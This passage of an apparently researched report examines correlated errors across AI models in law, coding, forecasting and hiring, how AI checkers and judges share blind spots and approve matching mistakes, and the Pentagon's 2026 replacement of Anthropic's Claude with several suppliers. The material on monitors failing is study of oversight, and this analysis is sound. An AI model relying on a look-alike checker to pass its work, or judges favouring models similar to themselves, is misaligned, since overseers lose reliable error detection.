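The models agreed with one another more than people did on most questions. The study measured the typical distance between an answer and the median answer, and lists this figure for 22 of the 25 questions. The models' answers were closer together on 13 of these, people's were closer together on five, and the two tied on four. On at least eight of the 25 questions, half or more of the models' answers were the same number. For example, nearly all their answers about a landlord's notice were 24 hours, and at least half of their answers about the price of a permit to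 demonstrate in a park were $50.

Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard, which calls for judgment, like a fixed rule. They think the models probably had not memorised the answers. But memorisation may explain more than they suggest, because 24 hours is California's presumption and US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. If so, the models mistook the correct answer under one law for the general answer, as in the landlord example.

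The experiment is good evidence that models from different companies can share a default. Corbo mentions comparing several models' answers as a safeguard, but on the question about notice, the models would usually have given the same number. The experiment is weaker evidence about legal practice, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and a lawyer would normally supply the facts of the case and let the model reason. The people in the study were also members of the public, and practising lawyers might have agreed on 24 hours too.

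Agreement can also be good, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. The Slaw column, which opposes homogenised judgments, accepts that judges need some conformity and cites a Canadian lawyer who wants more standardised written reasons. It objects to judges adopting a standard merely because a model tends to produce it.

### Style and substance

Programmers adopted AI assistants earlier than most professions, so there is a longer record of which parts of their work become uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, July 2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where everyone in a contest works on the same machine-learning problem.

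One sign of convergence was the choice of random seed, a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Its value is largely arbitrary, and many programmers choose 42 as a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

Burtch then measured how similar the programs were in their literal text, such as variable names, and in their approach to the problem. After ChatGPT's release, the text became steadily more alike, but the similarity of the approaches did not change significantly. The same was true among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the pattern.

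He attributes this to people delegating some choices and keeping others. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but let it choose the variable names, so the names converge while the algorithms stay varied. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, but this effect was about half as large as the effect on text.

By the same logic, a lawyer who has chosen her argument and asks AI to draft it will get more standardized prose, which does little harm. If she asks AI what a statute means or which arguments are available, she delegates the substance to it. Lawyers often use AI this way. Research was the most common use in the Texas survey, at 53%, and one of the top uses in ILTA's. The Slaw column cites a study in which models from different companies kept using the same small set of arguments in their essays.

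Kaggle may also preserve variety better than courts do, because contestants can see the scores and gain from finding an approach that others missed. A lawyer has a similar incentive only if an unusual argument has a reasonable chance of persuading the judge.

### Opposing counsel, appeals and other jurisdictions

Courts have defences against error that hospitals and banks lack. Each side pays someone to find mistakes in the other's case, the loser can often appeal, and courts in one state or country can reject a reading of the law that courts elsewhere have accepted. Judges also catch errors. In a 2026 insolvency case, an English judge queried a citation from the law firm Pinsent Masons and discovered that a junior lawyer had relied on AI. The lawyer's explanation was also inaccurate and generated by AI.

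Even imperfect checking can stop a misreading from spreading. Suppose lawyers rely on each mistaken judgment in four later cases, and someone catches the mistake in 80% of them. Each mistaken judgment then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the error dies out after about five judgments in total (1/(1 − 0.8)). If shared tools cut the detection rate to 70%, each mistaken judgment leads to 1.2 more, and the error keeps spreading until a higher court or a legislature corrects it. A modest loss of independence between the two sides could therefore allow errors to spread that would otherwise have died out.

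That loss is most likely when both lawyers and the judge use the same model. Each lawyer still wants to win, but neither will challenge an interpretation of the law that both their tools present as settled. Asking the model to argue for one side may not prevent this. The Slaw column cites a study of more than 140,000 legal memos in which ChatGPT tended to recommend prosecution even when the prompt came from the defence.

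Judges may also have less time to notice mistakes. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that when both sides have AI, they will produce more legal work to try to outdo each other. This could expose weak arguments, but they expect overloaded judges to take longer or delegate more to assistants. If those assistants rely on AI summaries, the court becomes less independent of the parties' tools.

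Many cases are effectively uncontested. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection suits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. Nobody in such a case is likely to challenge a misreading or pay for an appeal.

Contracts get even less scrutiny. Alex Smith of the legal software company iManage told Goodman that mistakes in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong. The lawyers on both sides may be content with a clause that their tools classify as standard. If thousands of contracts contain the same faulty clause, a single ruling against it could cast doubt on all of them at once, a correlated failure like that caused by a bad software update.

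Differences between jurisdictions help only while lawyers and judges are aware of them. A court in another state is free to reject the 24-hour rule, but if its lawyers use a model that defaults to it, the judge may never hear that there is a choice.

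## Tests of whether different companies' models fail together

A second AI model protects a bank, hospital or law firm from the first one's mistakes only if it is right when the first is wrong. Engineers tested this idea on ordinary software forty years ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

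Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

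Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If their errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs at the observed failure rates, but this happened on 1,255. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of those too, where independent errors would have produced an average of less than one shared failure.

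The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers overestimate reliability if they assume versions fail independently, not that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used several versions of its software in the A320 family. Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Shape of Code's *Reliability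 via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the method, now that language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

Two versions can also fail together safely if they give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. The danger is that both give the same wrong answer, because then nothing warns the operator.

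### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, is the largest test of shared errors in language models and covers more than 350 of them. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

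| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have nine wrong options, compared with three on Helm. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

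Models made more similar errors when they shared a company or a basic design. On Hugging Face, a shared design added 7.6 points. But more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern among trading agents. A buyer who switches companies but always picks from the most accurate models may therefore gain less variety than expected.

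Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.9% of these they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A firm that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against those errors.

The chance levels are probably too low, though, because they assume all wrong options are equally tempting. If a question asks for 7 × 8 and the wrong options are 54, 12 and 3, most people who get it wrong will choose 54. So even students who had never met would agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The study did not include a human comparison.

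Better models can have more similar errors and still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models each get 20% of questions wrong and share half their errors. Both are then wrong on 10% of questions. If two better models each get 5% wrong and share 80% of their errors, both are wrong on only 4%. The better pair is safer, but its second model is less useful as a backup because it correctly answers only a fifth of the questions the first one misses, compared with half for the weak pair.

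Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how much variety would help. Language models ranked real CVs for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings were independent, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. Variety among existing models therefore helped a lot, even though their rankings were far from independent. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject.

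### Forecasts and distilled models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amounted to "a single oracle with noise".

That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, so they correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose events happen half the time, and two forecasters choose unrelated numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correlation between their errors is

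0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of each forecaster's numbers. Two people guessing at random would seem to share more errors than the three AI models did. The CV data have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of typical models from different companies, but they calculated both models' errors by subtracting the same human rating.

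All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points. Spiro found no sign that this bias had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's release, but his small sample had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

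Models from different companies can also inherit faults from the same source. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus shared more security weaknesses than the corresponding groups of parent models. In a smaller experiment with programs that read handwritten digits, distillation made the programs' weaknesses more alike without making the individual programs noticeably easier to fool, so testing each one separately would have missed the change. A hospital comparing two suppliers would therefore need to ask what each model learned from, as well as who sells it.

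### When one model checks another

Shared errors are especially harmful when an institution uses one model to check another's work. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A checker with the same error rate rejects any answer that differs from its own. If the two models' errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten questions, and the checker will approve the roughly three mistakes where both chose the same wrong option. If both are wrong on 50 questions and agree on 60% of those, as pairs on Helm did, the checker will approve 30 mistakes.

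Goel and colleagues developed a measure of this similarity, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. If each gets 80% of four-option questions right, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

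In the grading experiment described earlier, nine AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Across 39 graded models, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate model deserves a high score and also tends to resemble an accurate judge. With accuracy held constant, the nine judges' correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were still statistically significant.

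Kim and colleagues' results help explain how this happens. They marked an answer correct if it matched the judge model's own answer. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it approved wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. An older model checking a newer one could therefore reject some of the newer model's best work while approving the mistakes they share.

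Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. If current models follow the same trend, checking one company's model with another's will give less protection than it used to.

These studies are good evidence that AI checkers can share blind spots, but they mostly tested models without outside help. A checker that looks up a citation in a legal database can catch an invented case even if it would have made the same mistake without the database. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are easier to check than to produce. They also could not show that similarity itself caused the higher scores, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

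### Monoculture, multiplicity and hard questions

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) examined two nearly opposite concerns. One is that all models act alike. The other, called multiplicity, is that many models are about equally accurate but give different answers about the same person, so someone's chance of a loan could depend on which model the bank bought. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found some support for both concerns. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. Even changing the prompt given to a single model produced some variety.

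This is good evidence against treating all language models as one. It is less reassuring for an institution that uses only two models, because if both misdiagnose a patient, a third model that would have been right doesn't help that patient when it is at another hospital.

A more basic objection is about what independence means. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model gets 10% of the easy questions wrong and 50% of the hard ones, and on any given question, an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

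| | Questions | Each model's errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 130 |

A researcher who knew only that each model had a 30% error rate would expect both to be wrong on 90 of the 1,000 questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). The actual number is 130. Within each group of questions, the overlap is exactly what chance would produce, so the 40 extra errors are not evidence of shared faults, although they look like it in the overall totals.

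Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had built a mathematical model of software failures around this idea. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, they let *θ*(*x*) (theta) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on an input *x*. If two programs fail independently on each input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

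In the example, this is 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13. The overlap matches the simple prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied the same reasoning to language models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They estimated the probability that a model handles an answer option correctly from the model's ability and the item's difficulty, as psychologists do when analysing exams. They then measured how much the models agreed beyond what these estimates predicted. On the leaderboard data that Kim's team had used, allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

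Their second experiment showed that adjusting for question difficulty can hide correlated errors. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the errors seemed almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method had estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so it treated a question that every OpenAI model missed as a hard question. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can make any pattern of errors look independent. They could not tell whether the models on Helm err independently or are so alike that the method cannot detect their correlated errors.

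A hospital would still see 130 joint failures in the example, whatever caused them. Knight and Leveson made the same point about software in 1986. The objection therefore weakens claims about why models fail together more than it weakens the warning against multiplying their error rates as if they were independent.

The remedy depends on why the models fail together. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, another supplier's model won't help, but a better scan might. If AI models fail on a case only because they learned from similar data, different training could help. The earlier comparison of skin-lesion diagnoses may be an example of the second case, because two AI models failed together more often than chance on the darkest skin, while two dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Researchers could try to separate these causes by measuring difficulty from human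 experts' answers instead of the models' own, although the result would depend on which experts they chose.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Asking models to give different answers does not reliably make them do so. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models by asking them to name things such as a letter or a city, and rewarding them for giving a different answer from another copy of the same model. The copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did. Models also did better when they listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. That method suits questions with many right answers, but it would be a poor way to choose a diagnosis.

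Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether a developer could train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Training each model on its own independent data would work well. If each of three models trained this way has a 10% chance of misjudging an applicant, all three will misjudge that applicant only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But independent data are expensive, so Cohen and colleagues asked how close a developer could get to this result with a single dataset.

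Whether models fail together depends on why they fail. Training usually involves some random choices, such as a model's starting values. If an unlucky choice causes the error, the developer can retrain on the same data with new random choices, and the chance that every version fails may drop quickly. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for methods whose results depend mainly on the random choices and only slightly on which sample of data the developer collected.

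Training again won't help if the dataset lacks the necessary examples. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual career history that a model can learn to recognise only from examples. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and every model trained on that sample may then reject such people. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take about 460 qualified applicants. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

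Their results are mathematical and concern yes-or-no decisions, so developers would still have to test whether the approach works for language models. If it does, one provider could offer a profession several models that make different errors, though an outage at that provider could still stop them all. Gaps in the training data would be harder to fix. Leading companies train on much of the same public text, so all their models may handle a disease or legal rule poorly if it is rare in that text. One provider could fill such a gap with private hospital records or legal commentary, which could also make its errors less like its rivals'. But if no other provider could obtain the same material, that provider would also become harder to replace.

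## The Pentagon's move from one AI model to several suppliers

Because AI models share some errors, a second model gives a customer only limited protection from the first one's mistakes, but the customer may need a second supplier for other reasons, such as a dispute with the first. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude was the only AI model publicly known to run on its classified networks, and took about seven months to replace Claude. During that time it signed agreements with eight other companies, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier again.

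### Two restrictions on use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size that summer, but only Claude became part of classified work. Staff used it through software from Palantir, a defence technology company whose Maven system analyses intelligence.

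Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human input. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

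Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that its own policies restrict autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A senior official said no vendor should insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge these laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic said the proposed wording would let the military disregard them.

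On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

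### Opposite rulings in California and Washington

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged it in two courts.

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 27 August the California court found that Anthropic could do neither. Once the company has delivered a model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said it could no longer trust the company. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"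 to a deal, which the court cited as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

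At the same hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because the two would be totally different. His point supports the Pentagon's case better than Michael's memo did. Anthropic couldn't change a model it had delivered, but it would decide how to train the next one, which a military that wants the best available AI needs. However, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it, and any other company could also train its next model in a way the Pentagon disliked.

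On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of defence contractors' work for it (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

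### Seven months to replace one model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model takes minutes, but the rest of the work takes far longer. The Pentagon had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and each replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

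Staff also had to learn how the new models fail. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new models made different ones.

The Pentagon set its staff a deadline of 1 September, 180 days from 5 March. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

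Many civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Staff at these agencies could presumably do without a general assistant for a while, but the Pentagon had built Claude into systems it was using in a war.

The Pentagon's seven months are a rough measure of how long it takes to switch suppliers. A court order in March temporarily blocked some of the government's actions against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The move was probably easier than it would be elsewhere. Kahn described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own, and without any connection to weapons. Many users also reached the model through Palantir's software, so they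 could keep the same system when the model changed, though they still depended on Palantir.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Both men had reasons to describe the move as a success, and neither gave error rates from before and after it. Everything they said could be compatible with a rise in unnoticed mistakes, which was Kahn's concern.

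One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

### Who had power over whom

A customer that depends on one supplier may be unable to stop using its product even after finding a fault. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, yet kept using Claude for months. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran that began the weekend after Trump's order.

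One explanation is that the Pentagon couldn't do without Claude, which would be clear evidence that dependence weakens oversight. The other, which is closer to the California court's view, is that officials never thought Claude was dangerous and so had no urgent reason to remove it. Either way, the Pentagon would have struggled to withdraw Claude quickly if someone had found a serious fault, because it had no other model ready on its classified networks.

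Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's power was limited, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, but the contract still bound the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Needing that permission would matter most to a customer with no other model to use.

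The Pentagon had much more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over it. The company feared losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related customers and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the dispute. Still, Anthropic kept its two restrictions, so neither side could force the other to give in.

Few customers could treat a supplier this way. A hospital can't order every other hospital to drop a software supplier or threaten to force that supplier to sell. But switching suppliers would involve the same slow work of reconnecting systems and retraining staff, and the hospital would have less money to pay for it.

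Trump's order also shows that many institutions can lose access to a model at the same time, even when nothing is wrong with it. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies stopped using Claude within about a week. A profession that relied on one provider could also lose access all at once if that provider lost a lawsuit, went bankrupt or was sanctioned.

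### The new contracts

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The department also planned to add more models at every classification level to GenAI.mil, which had started with only Google's Gemini, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

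The eight agreements may provide fewer than eight separate models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and a cloud company may only host a model that another supplier on the list trained. In May, it was unclear which companies already had permission to run their products on classified networks. By October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using models from xAI (now part of SpaceX), OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron.

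Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because its supplier might have fallen behind competitors. He was arguing for getting the best product. The Pentagon could do that without keeping a second model ready for each task or checking one model's answers against another's, and the May release doesn't commit it to either. Sankar said the people who build each application choose its model. If most of them choose the same one, the Pentagon could end up depending on a single model again.

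American purchasing rules address lock-in mainly through contract terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, telling civilian agencies to seek protections when they buy AI, such as the ability to move data and models. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it did not cover the Pentagon's classified use of Claude.

### Standby, split use and cross-checking

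A multi-vendor rule can require an institution to keep a second supplier on standby, to split its work between suppliers, or to have one model check another. Each of these arrangements protects against a different risk. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 yes-or-no decisions to make, and model A is wrong in 2% of cases and model B in 4%. Using model A alone would result in 200 errors.

**A standby supplier covers outages.** If A is unavailable for 1% of the 10,000 cases, B decides those 100 and gets about four wrong, compared with two for A. Keeping the service running is worth two extra errors. But a standby doesn't protect against faults that go unnoticed, and it may fail too if both models run in the same data centre.

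The Pentagon had contracts with four AI companies in 2025 but still had only one model in its classified work, which shows that a contract alone doesn't provide a backup. A useful rule would require the institution to install and approve a second model, connect it to the same data and occasionally run real work on it. The institution would need to make these preparations even if it had a legal right to switch suppliers.

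**Splitting cases between models limits how many decisions one fault can affect.** If the hospital sends half of its cases to each model, it will normally make 300 errors, 100 more than with A alone. But if a bad update raised A's error rate to 20%, the hospital would make 1,200 errors (1,000 from A and 200 from B) instead of the 2,000 it would make with A alone.

Split use adds 100 errors in normal times and prevents 800 during the fault. It reduces total errors only if A is faulty more than about 11% of the time, which would be a terrible record. The case for splitting is stronger if many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out, or if comparing A's results with B's helps staff notice the fault sooner. If the two models are equally accurate, splitting adds no errors in normal times.

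Cross-checking catches errors in individual decisions. Two models, A and B, examine every case, and a person reviews the cases where they disagree. If A is wrong in 2% of cases, B is wrong in 4%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.08%. If B instead fails on half of the cases that A gets wrong, both will be wrong in 1%.

| In 10,000 cases | Independent errors | B fails on half of A's errors |
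|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody is alerted | 8 | 100 |
| Only A wrong | 192 | 100 |
| Only B wrong | 392 | 300 |
| Cases a person must review | 584 | 400 |

Because of the shared errors, cross-checking would miss 100 of A's 200 errors instead of eight. It would still halve A's errors, provided the reviewer always decided correctly. Staff would have to review four cases for each of A's errors they caught, compared with about three if the errors were independent.

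A less accurate second model can be a better checker if it shares fewer of the first model's mistakes. If model C is wrong in only 2% of cases but fails on 80% of those that A gets wrong, both would be wrong in 160 cases, and C would miss 60 more of A's errors than the weaker model B. Tests have found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a hospital should measure how often two models fail together on its own cases before it buys the second.

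### The price of a second supplier

A second model may be worse at the job, as B is in this example, and this does the most harm when an institution splits its work between the two. The institution also has to test both models. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new model by giving it tasks that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and other models. If four suppliers each released a new model every three months, there would be 16 models a year to evaluate, compared with four from a single supplier. An institution that can't afford this much testing may end up with several poorly tested models instead of one it understands well.

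Each supplier with access to confidential data gives attackers another possible way in. If each of four suppliers independently has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). An institution can reduce this risk by running the models on its own machines or by giving each supplier access to only part of its data, although a standby model needs access to the same data as the model it would replace.

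Access to several models could help or hinder staff. Kahn told DefenseScoop that it helps people learn, because they can compare answers and see that the systems don't all work alike. But staff who switch between models also have to remember each one's weaknesses, and the Pentagon's users needed months to learn Claude's.

Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to insist on limits. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. People who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI will see this as an advantage. It is a drawback if a supplier knows about a weakness in its model that the customer underestimates, because the customer can switch to a competitor whose model has the same weakness. But competition did not remove every limit. According to Scientific American, OpenAI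 first accepted the Pentagon's terms and added protections against surveillance only after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The revised terms, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, prohibit the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

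## British and European rules on critical suppliers and switching

The Pentagon was big enough to sign up eight suppliers within months of falling out with one. Most banks and hospitals have to choose from what suppliers already offer, so governments have tried to make their dependence less dangerous. Britain and the EU now directly supervise the financial sector's most important suppliers. The EU has also given customers in every sector rights that should make it easier to switch suppliers.

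### How Britain designates a supplier

A critical third party is a supplier that financial authorities supervise directly because many institutions depend on it. In 2021 a Bank of England committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). Parliament created powers for that oversight in 2023.

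The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them. A large market share is therefore not enough by itself. If 500 small brokers used one AI model to write marketing emails and the four largest banks used another to approve payments, the banks' provider would be much more likely to qualify.

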